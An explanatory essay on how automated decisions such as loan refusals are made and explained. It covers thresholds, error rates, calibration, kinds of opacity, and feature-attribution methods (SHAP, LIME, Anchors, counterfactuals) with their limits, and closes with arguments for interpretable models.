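# Explaining automated decisions and judging whether they are right

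## How automated decisions are made and why their reasoning is hard to inspect

An automated decision system is software that decides a case or recommends a decision that a person may accept or reject. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, public agencies to work out who qualifies for care at home, and hospitals to pick out patients for extra treatment. Some systems are short lists of rules that a clerk could apply by hand. Others contain thousands or billions of numbers that a computer calculated from past cases, and often even the people who built the system can't follow how it turned one applicant's details into an answer.

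People who are refused tend to ask why. They may want an explanation, which describes how the system reached the decision, or a justification, which shows why the decision is right or at least acceptable. A decision can have one without the other, as when a bank can describe exactly how it reached a foolish refusal, or when no one can describe the process that led to a sound one.

### From an applicant's record to a refusal

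Lending is a convenient example because it involves few steps. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose model uses an applicant's income, employment status, existing debt and credit history to estimate the likelihood of default as a number between 0 and 1. If the number exceeds a set level, the lender rejects the application.

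In an invented example, a person with a low income and some missed payments applies for a loan. The bank's model estimates a 24% probability that the applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone above 20%, so it rejects the application.

The bank has to choose features, the recorded facts about a case that the system takes as input. FICO, the company whose credit scores nearly all American lenders use, publishes roughly how it weights its score: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. The score doesn't include income, so a bank that wants to use income has to collect it separately. Anything the bank doesn't record has no effect on the result. If the applicant missed payments during a stay in hospital, and the form has no box for that, the estimate won't reflect the hospital stay.

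The bank also needs a target, the outcome that the model learns to predict. This has to be something the bank can look up for past borrowers, such as whether they fell three months behind within two years of taking out the loan. That event is presumably a measurable stand-in for what the bank wants, which is to make money or to lend responsibly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, observe that using a target changes what people debate. In their example, a college trains a model to predict applicants' grades and admits the highest scorers. Staff no longer debate how much an essay should count against a test result, because the model learns those weights from data. They debate the target instead, and the target must somehow include any other aim the college has, such as leadership or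 financial need.

Then comes training. In logistic regression, about the simplest model in common use, each feature has a weight. The model adds up the weights that apply to the applicant and a fixed formula turns the sum into a probability. With just two yes-or-no features, the bank's model might be

$$z = -2.75 + 0.60\,(\text{low income}) + 1.00\,(\text{missed payments}), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

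where each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. An applicant with neither mark has $z=-2.75$ and an estimated default probability of about 6%. The applicant in the example has $z=-1.15$, which gives 24%.

The three numbers in the formula for $z$ are calculated from records of past borrowers. The training procedure starts with arbitrary values, computes $p$ for every past borrower, and assigns each a penalty, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to what that borrower did. It then shifts the numbers slightly in whichever direction lowers the total penalty, and repeats this until no small shift lowers it further. So no one at the bank decided that missed payments should count for more than a low income.

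The model produces only the 24% score. The system turns that score into a refusal by comparing it with a threshold, the score at which the decision switches from approval to refusal, which the bank sets as a matter of policy. A bank with a threshold of 25% could run the same model on the same applicant and approve the loan. The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

The refusal may or may not be final. Tajouri and colleagues define a decision as an allocation of resources that changes the state of things, and a recommendation as only a suggestion that someone make a decision. They consider "decision tools" a misnomer for most of these systems because the people in charge can ignore the output, though they add that the resulting decisions are no less consequential. The system has made a recommendation if the 24% goes to a loan officer with the word "refuse" beside it,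 and a decision if a rejection letter goes out overnight. If the officer sees two hundred such cases a day and always follows the suggestion, the process is in practice hard to distinguish from sending the letter automatically.

Nobody knows very precisely how common each arrangement is. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of the firms' uses of AI, and fully autonomous decisions in 2%. The 2026 round asked about AI agents, systems that can carry out a task in several steps. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No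 more than 9% used agents for steps such as approving customer outcomes, or planned to within a year. The first survey's 2% is a share of AI uses, while the second's is a share of firms. Neither survey shows how many ordinary credit models, which few people would call agents, reject applicants without human review.

### Two kinds of mistake, and calibration

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and 100 of them would default if the bank lent to everyone. The bank refuses the 200 whose estimated probability of default is above 20%.

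| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Approved | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 140 people in the top row who would have repaid are false positives. "Positive" means the system flagged them for default, as in a positive medical test. The 40 who got a loan and defaulted are false negatives. The false positive rate is 140 out of the 900 who would repay, or about 16%, and the false negative rate is 40 out of the 100 who would default, or 40%. If the bank raises its threshold, it refuses fewer people, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. Only a model that separated the two groups perfectly would allow a threshold with no errors of either kind.

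Counting both kinds together can mislead. The bank in the table treats 820 out of 1,000 applicants correctly, but it would have treated 900 correctly by approving everyone. It may still be wise to use the model, because one default can cost a lender far more than one repaid loan earns, and the percentage of correct answers doesn't account for that difference. The bank also can't fill in the top row from its own records, since people it refuses never get a loan to repay.

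A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that among all the applicants to whom it gives a 24% chance of default, 24 in every 100 default. One applicant's outcome can't show whether the model is calibrated. Decisions based on a calibrated model can still be wrong. If a bank refuses 100 applicants to whom a perfectly calibrated model gives 24%, it turns away 76 who would have repaid. A model that gives each of the 1,000 applicants in the table the same estimate of 10% is also perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the bank choose between them.

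### Written rules, learned models and language models

Automated decisions are older than machine learning. A bank can write down a policy, such as refusing anyone with two missed payments in the past year and an income below some figure, and have a programmer turn it into software. Many public agencies determine eligibility for benefits this way. The decisions are consistent, and anyone who can read the rules can check a case against them.

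Automating a written policy can still go badly wrong. Barocas and colleagues note that programmers may mistranslate the policy, find it vague and end up making policy themselves, or write faulty code. Over some twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from flawed software. Fixed rules also leave no room for facts that nobody foresaw. One American state used a system to assess whether sick people should get a caregiver, and its form had a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. A human reader would have seen at once that this was absurd, but the form had nowhere to record the amputation. None of these systems used machine learning, and anyone with access to the rules could have inspected every step.

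With a learned model, people supply examples and a target, and training produces the rule. The target can be an outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults, or a past human judgment. Barocas and colleagues discuss essay-grading software trained on teachers' grades. Good essays tend to contain sophisticated vocabulary, so a model that rewards long words will often give the right grade without checking whether the essay makes sense. High agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that the model reaches its answers as people do.

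Logistic regression is at the simple end of this family. Gradient boosting was the most common type in the Bank of England survey, at 32% of reported uses. A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and training builds each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

A language model is a very large learned model that continues text. Developers fit its weights by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing, and then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. To use one for lending, a bank could put its policy and the applicant's file into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and ask for a decision. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, the software picks one, and the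 process repeats until the answer is complete.

Much of the earlier pipeline has no clear counterpart when a language model makes the decision. No one chose default as the target, and the bank's past borrowers may have played no role. There is no threshold unless the prompt sets one, and the model may write "refuse" just because it was the likelier continuation. If the bank asks for a probability, the model may well write "24%", but it generates that figure as text, like the rest of the answer. The bank would have to test such figures against real outcomes before treating them as calibrated. If the software picks at random among likely continuations, the same file can get a different verdict on a second run. The model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, a practice called chain of thought, but that reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

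According to DIGIT, generative AI, which includes language models, made up 56% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported in 2026. The largest area of use for AI of all types was operations and IT, so this figure doesn't show the share of lending decisions that involve generative AI.

### Where the opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the elements relevant to its result. The same system can therefore be clear to its programmer and opaque to an applicant it assesses. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the related point that opacity depends on the user as well as the system, and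 calls this underappreciated.

Most later writers start from Jenna Burrell's classification. Her 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* separated three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and a form that comes from the way machine learning works at scale. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), she separated them because she thought one has to recognise which form is present to match it with a remedy.

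Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to understand. A court in Wisconsin sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, and the judge cited a high-risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the chance of reoffending. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had arrived at the score, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. Müller uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where an institution tells people that the system has decided, although the institution could find out the reasons if it wanted to. Companies may keep a method secret to protect a product from competitors or to make a fraud filter harder to game. But this secrecy is a choice, not a mathematical necessity, and a court or a legislature can overrule it.

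People without technical training may struggle to understand a decision even when nobody hides anything. Suppose the bank sends its refused applicant the two-feature formula above. A reader comfortable with exponentials could see exactly how it produced the 24%, but many applicants would learn little from it. The bank, or an adviser working for the applicant, could explain the formula in plain language. For a model this small, an accurate explanation takes two sentences.

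Translation is less helpful for the third of Burrell's forms of opacity, a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the demands of "human-scale reasoning". *Data over dialogue* (2025), which is about medical AI, calls this "cognitive mismatch" and says that the process leading to the output can't be put in terms humans can understand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* adds that even people who are competent to understand such a machine in principle may fail in practice, because it has too many connections and weights to go through.

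Even a modest neural network is hard to inspect. If the bank feeds 20 features through two layers of 100 units to a single output, the network has 2,000 weights between the features and the first layer, 10,000 between the layers and 100 leading to the output. Adding a constant for each unit, including the output, brings the total to 12,301 numbers. Income enters through 100 of those weights, and each unit in the first layer mixes it with the 19 other features, so no single weight represents how much income matters. The network may well respond to something like a household living beyond its means, but training only reduced the penalty for errors on past borrowers. Nothing in that process required the network to represent the idea in one place or in a form that a loan officer would recognise.

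### What publishing the code or the weights would achieve

Requiring companies to publish their code works well for systems of written rules, because the code contains the rules and a programmer can trace any case through them by hand. The code for a learned model is mostly generic. It consists of the training procedure and the formula for combining weights with features, and much the same program could predict loan defaults or crop yields. The weights contain what is specific to a particular bank's lending.

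If the bank published the model's parameters too, anyone could recompute the applicant's 24% exactly. A gradient-boosted model with 500 trees, each six questions deep, would produce that estimate by adding up 500 numbers, one per tree, after as many as 3,000 yes-or-no questions. A low income may push the estimate up in one tree and down in another, depending on debts, the age of the account and whatever else that tree asks about. The full list of questions and answers would be a true and complete record of how the bank got to 24%, but nobody could hold it in mind or tell from reading it whether income or the missed payments counted more against the applicant. A language model has billions of weights, so its record is longer by many orders of magnitude, and some developers have put their models' weights online without making the answers any easier to account for.

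Tajouri and colleagues use definitions from a report for the European Parliament. "Transparency" means access to a system's internal workings, including its code, documentation and training data. "Explainability" requires meaningful information beyond those materials. Publishing the materials therefore makes a system transparent but may not make it any more explainable.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on machine learning in astronomy, reports a distinction that Søgaard drew in 2023 between not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input and not knowing why its training data produced the weights it has. An applicant might accept that missed payments raised the estimate and still want to know why they raised it so much. Perhaps most of the missed payments in the training data occurred during a recession, or the bank's past customers differed from its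 present ones. The weights can't show whether either explanation is right, and finding out may take a research project even with the training data in hand.

Publishing a model is still useful because it ends the secrecy and lets outsiders run the model, change one input at a time, and count errors on their own cases. Methods that assign each feature a share of the credit for an output start from this kind of probing. However, they produce a summary of the calculation, which can misrepresent how the model reached its output.

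*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) separates accidental opacity, which comes from secrecy, poor documentation or bad interface design, from opacity that is intrinsic to complex models, such as a deep network that reads chest X-rays. It argues that institutions should reduce the accidental kind and manage the intrinsic kind instead of trying to eliminate it. That seems reasonable for X-rays, which no short formula over pixels can read adequately. It is less convincing for lending. A bank that uses 500 decision trees when a small formula would predict default nearly as well has chosen its opacity, even if no expert can now make the model transparent.

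Müller draws a slightly different distinction, between standard opacity and "deep opacity". Standard opacity affects experts along with everyone else, though he allows that an expert analyst can sometimes overcome it. Deep opacity, he argues, is something no one can remove, even with perfect expertise, because nobody can know what a dataset will reveal until someone analyses it or combines it with another, and methods not yet invented may reveal more. A person who lets a lender see a year of bank transactions can't know what the lender might infer from them, and the lender doesn't know either. Müller concludes that informed consent and guarantees of anonymity are therefore often impossible. The argument seems sound for privacy, but it is less relevant to a decision that a bank has already made, where the data, model and method are all fixed and the difficulty is in understanding what happened.

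Some philosophers doubt that complexity is the main obstacle to understanding a model. Emily Sullivan, whom *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* cites, argues that scientific understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", roughly a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. By the same reasoning, a bank would need strong independent evidence about why people default to learn much from even a transparent model, and with that evidence it could learn something from an opaque one. This argument has some force for scientists, who want to understand a phenomenon in general. But an applicant wants to know why the bank refused one application, and good evidence about defaults in general doesn't show which facts led to that refusal.

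A more common objection is that people are black boxes too. Loan officers can't accurately explain their own reasoning, so it seems unfair to demand this of software. Barocas and colleagues reply that software should be compared with organisations, which usually made credit, hiring and admissions decisions through formal procedures, with written criteria and chances to challenge the result. Organisations adopted those protections because individual judgment is unreliable and hard to inspect. Barocas and colleagues quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who says that we require reasons from decision makers "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". On this view, an organisation's duty to account for its decisions still applies when software takes them over. The reply doesn't show that traditional lenders met that duty well, and often they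 surely didn't.

### Chains of suppliers

Unlike the bank described so far, lenders often don't own the models they use. A lender might buy a credit score from one company and an income check from another, have a hosted language model summarise the applicant's bank statements, and then apply its own threshold. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026), an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, describes an AI-assisted decision as the product of a chain. Several organisations may each control one part of it, such as a model, a database, a set of lending rules or the step where a person can intervene. The organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs.

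Part of this is ordinary secrecy, now between companies, and part is that the evidence doesn't exist. Jankov and Piernot note that firms often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds or any processing applied afterwards. Suppliers also update or replace hosted models. Suppose the refused applicant complains in the autumn about a decision from the spring, and the bank runs the same file again and gets 19%, which is below the threshold. The supplier may have changed its model, somebody may have edited the prompt, or the income check may now use newer records. Without version records and change logs, the bank can't tell which, and no expert can work it out later, however well they understand models of that type.

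Jankov and Piernot offer no measurements, but the UK surveys suggest that the situation is common. In 2024, 46% of firms told the Bank of England that they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. According to the survey, the partial understanding was largely due to models bought from third parties. Outside suppliers provided 65% of the AI uses in human resources, the department that screens job applicants. By 2026, DIGIT reports, third parties supplied 39% of all the AI systems in the survey, up from 33%, and a larger share, 53%, of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35%. About a third of respondents named limited transparency into external systems as a major constraint on using them. The figures are self-reported and the respondents changed between rounds, so the trend is less precise than the percentages suggest.

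## Explaining one decision by its inputs

A full record of how 500 decision trees arrived at 24% is no use to a refused applicant, so lenders and researchers look for shorter accounts. A local explanation covers a single output, and a global explanation covers the whole model. Tajouri and colleagues' local explanation splits one applicant's score into a contribution from each feature. Their global explanation averages the size of those contributions over many applicants to rank the features. This ranking can mislead about an individual. Missed payments may matter most across a bank's customers, but they can't be why the bank refused someone who never missed one.

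Most local methods are post hoc, which means people apply them to a finished model. Often they only require running the model on chosen inputs and observing the outputs, so the same method can work on a neural network, gradient-boosted trees or a supplier's model whose weights the bank has never seen. Ideally the result is a faithful explanation, one that correctly identifies which factors drove the output and how they did so.

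### Dividing the estimate among the features

Suppose the bank replaces its two-feature formula with a large gradient-boosted model, which also gives the refused applicant an estimate of 24%. The threshold stays at 20%. The bank picks a reference applicant who has an adequate income and no missed payments but is otherwise identical, and whose estimate is 10%. It then runs the model on the two intermediate profiles, each of which differs from the refused applicant in only one of those two features.

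| Missed payments | Low income | Estimated chance of default | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 10% | Approve |
| Yes | No | 18% | Approve |
| No | Yes | 12% | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 24% | Refuse |

Together the two marks account for the 14-point difference between 10% and 24%. How much each one adds depends on which is added first. Starting from the reference, missed payments add 8 points and low income then adds 6. In the other order, low income adds 2 and missed payments then add 12. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, averages each mark's contribution over all orders. Missed payments get (8 + 12)/2 = 10 points, and low income gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4.

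A set of shares like this is a feature attribution. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write the share of feature $j$ among $d$ features as

$$\Phi_j(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq [d]\setminus j}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup j,x)-v(J,x)\bigr)$$

Here $J$ is a set of features that already have the applicant's values, and $v(J,x)$ is the model's output when the remaining features have reference values. The large bracket is the change from adding feature $j$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $J$ come before it. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, usually averages the output over many reference cases from a dataset instead of using one. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so the software avoids evaluating them all. KernelSHAP estimates the shares from a sample of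 subsets, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees.

The choice of reference can change the main reason given for a refusal, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined a Shapley procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in American refusal notices. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a favourable reference, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues favour an approved reference close to the threshold, because the notice should show where the application fell short of approval. In the table above, the approved profile closest to the threshold is the one at 18%, with missed payments and an adequate income. Measured against that profile, low income gets 6 points and missed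 payments get none, so low income becomes the main reason for the refusal.

Both sets of shares add up exactly, to 14 points and to 6. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact total doesn't show that the reference was appropriate. It also warns about grouping related features before dividing the score. An applicant can't tell from a large share for "revolving credit" whether the trouble was a high balance or a low credit limit.

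### Fitting a simpler model nearby

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, approximates how a model behaves near one case. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They describe roughly how the model's output changes with each feature for records similar to the applicant's.

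The table's four profiles are few enough to do this by hand. If all four count equally, the best-fitting linear formula gives missed payments 10 points and low income 4, which are also the Shapley values. If each feature that differs from the applicant's record halves a profile's weight, the coefficients are 10.7 and 4.7, and the formula puts the applicant at 23.6% instead of 24%. As the weight concentrates on the closest profiles, the coefficients approach 12 and 6, the drops from changing one feature at a time. Whoever runs LIME has to choose how quickly the weight falls off, and nothing about the loan determines that choice.

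### Rules that hold a decision in place, and changes that reverse it

Anchors, from the same three researchers in 2018, explain a decision with a rule that nearly guarantees it. For the refused applicant, the rule would be "low income and missed payments", since neither leads to refusal alone. A rule's coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it, and its precision is the share of those cases that get the same decision. If 50 of 1,000 applicants have both low income and missed payments, and the bank refuses 47 of them, the rule has a coverage of 5% and a precision of 94%. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) gives a real example from a dataset of 1,000 credit cases. The rule for one refusal was a checking-account code of at most 1.5 and a loan term above 31.5 months. The dataset labels that applicant a good risk, so a rule can accurately describe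 a refusal that is mistaken.

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Formally, if $c(x)$ is the decision for input $x$, the method looks for the smallest change $v$ that reverses it:

$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x+v)\neq c(x)$$

Someone has to define the "smallest" change, which means deciding how many euros of income are equivalent to one missed payment. Günther and colleagues also note that practical software uses search shortcuts, so it finds a nearby change but can't guarantee that it is the nearest. Still, anyone who can run the model can check a given counterfactual. Some counterfactuals are odd. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, one refused applicant would have received a more favourable decision by asking to borrow more, and LIME likewise gave the loan amount a positive weight.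 This may be a faithful description of a strange model, but that doesn't mean it would help the applicant get the refusal reversed.

An attribution and a counterfactual answer different questions, so they can differ on how much a feature mattered. In the loan example, the Shapley values divide the gap between the two estimates, 10% and 24%, into 10 points for missed payments and 4 for low income. This suggests that missed payments were the main problem and low income a minor one. But without the missed payments the estimate would be 12%, and with an adequate income it would be 18%. Either change alone would have brought approval, so each feature was necessary for the refusal. The Shapley calculation doesn't use the approval threshold, so if the bank refused everyone above 15%, the shares would still be 10 and 4, even though fixing the income would no longer be enough.

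Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which this would hurt the applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default (the $z$ in the earlier formula) by 4 when they occur together, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, independently. The Shapley rule assigns 2 to each of the first two features, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting either omitted feature would have lowered the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

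Ranking features by how much the result changes when each one changes alone can miss features that matter. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two features is bad, and both are. Fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so both features score zero. The Shapley rule attributes half the penalty to each, which seems much closer to the truth.

### Why very different models can get the same attribution

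Someone who learns that low income added points to the estimate will probably infer that earning a little more would lower it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such an inference can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

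Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the applicant, $\mu$ the baseline (the distribution of reference cases) and $\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j$ the share of feature $j$. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

Some models add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. An attribution method $\Phi$ is linear if, for every such model, each feature gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model: $\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j=\Phi(f_j,\mu_j,x_j)$.

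The theorem also needs two assumptions about the setting:

- Feature $j$ varies continuously around the applicant's value $x_j$, and part of the baseline lies outside the interval from $x_j-\delta$ to $x_j+\delta$ that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that follow either of the behaviours in question inside that interval and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

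Suppose the user wants to know whether the estimate rises or falls as income increases near $x_j$, and may apply any rule $h$ to the attribution to decide. Take one specific rising pattern and one specific falling pattern. Let $\text{Spec}(h)$ be the rule's lowest chance of a right answer over all models that follow the rising pattern, and $\text{Sens}(h)$ its lowest chance over all models that follow the falling one. Then

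$$\text{Spec}(h)\le 1-\text{Sens}(h)$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit by scoring 0.5 on both. A rule that always recognises the falling pattern is not guaranteed any chance of recognising the rising one.

To see why, suppose a model uses only income. It gives 24% to an applicant who earns €1,500 a month, and its average over the baseline is 10%. Completeness then fixes income's share at 14 points, whatever else the model does. In one such model, the estimate falls steadily as income grows. In another, it rises between €1,400 and €1,600 and then drops steeply, by just enough to keep the average at 10%. Income gets 14 points in both, but a small pay rise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, they construct a model with both by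 adjusting its outputs far from the applicant.

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. They work well for linear models. In the small formula from the previous section, the Shapley values for the log-odds, measured against an applicant with neither mark, are the weights, 1.00 and 0.60. But Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions showed if a feature affected the output, and in which direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

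Another way to learn how a feature affects a decision is to change the feature and run the model again. For ten features, and assuming the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in a feature moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms. A bank that wants to know what a higher income would do is surely better off running the model at higher incomes than interpreting a SHAP value.

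Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about more methods. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the original decision had left open. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP values, Anchors with a precision below 100%, and counterfactuals that may not be the nearest are all uninformative. All three become informative once the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth. Every real model has some limit, but applicants rarely know it. The standard is strict because it counts only what a recipient can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future work and accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging.

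### When methods disagree

Different methods often explain the same output differently. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that their median rank correlations (1 means the same ranking, 0 no relation) were below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. *XALIGN* (2026), whose case studies include German credit data, found that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes disagree even on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

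*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because many of these methods compute different quantities. *GRANITE* (2026) traces the differences to how a method fills in the features it removes and how it treats features that act jointly. The loan example has already given three pairs of values for missed payments and low income: 10 and 4, 12 and 6, and, with another reference, 0 and 6. Each pair correctly answers a different question, but the bank chooses the question and may not tell the applicant which one it chose.

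Instability within a single method is harder to excuse. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict from census data whether people earn over $50,000, froze it, and repeatedly explained its output for the same 120 people. In some runs, Patel first rounded ages into three, five or ten bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but the SHAP value for age changed substantially without a change of class for between 45% and 94%, depending on the bands. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel reran it with different random samples. But the order of the features barely changed and the top three stayed the same, so a notice listing only the top reasons might well have stayed the same too. The study used one model and one dataset, and rounding the ages also changed the model's input.

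Feature rankings also become unreliable when features are collinear, meaning that they carry much the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once, and reports that the top SHAP feature was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. The paper criticizes drawing conclusions from a single trained model, not SHAP itself, which computes the right values for each model.

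Comparing methods can't settle which one is faithful, because even when two methods agree, neither need be faithful to the model (*How do features act in an individual prediction?*, 2026). Tests of faithfulness can also conflict. One common test removes the features that an explanation names and checks that the score drops, while another keeps only those features and checks that the score stays about the same. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, if either of two bad features is enough to trigger a penalty, an explanation that names only one of them passes the test that keeps that feature and fails the test that removes it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test has to depend on what the explanation is for.

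### Models that people can read

A bank could avoid most of these problems by using a model that people can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for this. Its central argument is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the recipient can't tell which cases those are.

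An explanation can also match the outputs but be wrong about which features produced them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model, with race as one of its inputs, to the scores from COMPAS, the program used to predict reoffending in the Loomis case, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race.

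Rudin's central argument is strong against LIME, which builds a second model, but weaker against a counterfactual. "With an adequate income your estimate would have been 18%" is exactly true of the bank's model, although it leaves out almost everything else. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change varies from person to person, and because a single counterfactual doesn't help a decision maker who has to combine the score with facts outside the database.

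Readable models include rule lists, which are short series of if-then statements, and generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature. With an additive model, a loan officer can look up what any income contributes to the prediction without knowing the applicant's other details. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, describes additive models as very powerful when their curves come from small boosted trees. The explainable boosting machine is a model of this type.

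These models lose mainly the joint effects. For example, a formula that gives each mark a fixed weight in the log-odds can match the first three rows of the loan table, but it then puts the refused applicant at about 21% instead of 24%. The bank would still refuse, but with a threshold of 22% the two models would disagree.

Many people assume that readability costs accuracy. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes and debts. She points out that a well-known American defence-agency chart of the trade-off had no data behind it and no units on its axes. Her own example is a learned list of three rules, which predicts arrest within two years for:

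- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three.

The simpler model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors, on data from one Florida county. This reflects poorly on COMPAS but is weak evidence about black boxes in general, because Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would be readable if its maker published it.

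Newer comparisons test the claim better. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with nine alternatives. In the main comparison, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and the best two opaque models scored 0.8439 and 0.8440, well within the equivalence margin the study had set in advance. It also took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while one of the opaque models took 19 minutes.

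Evidence from other datasets mostly agrees, but it has gaps. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining shortfall could still be costly for a lender with a million customers. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. It compared them only with one another, not with black boxes, so its results can't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable method. None of the sixteen was consistently best at classification, so a bank would have to try several. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train.

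Rudin concedes that readable models take more effort and expertise to build and that some high-stakes tasks may require a black box, though she hadn't found such a task. This matters more for images and free text, where deep networks have large advantages and the inputs are pixels or words instead of named facts.

Even for tables, some of the most accurate models are now large pretrained networks that take past cases as part of their input. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last layer of such networks so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. Performance on 55 datasets stayed about the same. A loan officer could then see which past borrowers counted towards the 24%, but the remaining layers, which are as opaque as before, still determine which borrowers count as similar.

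Rudin proposes that no organisation should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A bank using a 500-tree model would then have to train an additive model on the same past borrowers and publish both error rates.

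## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

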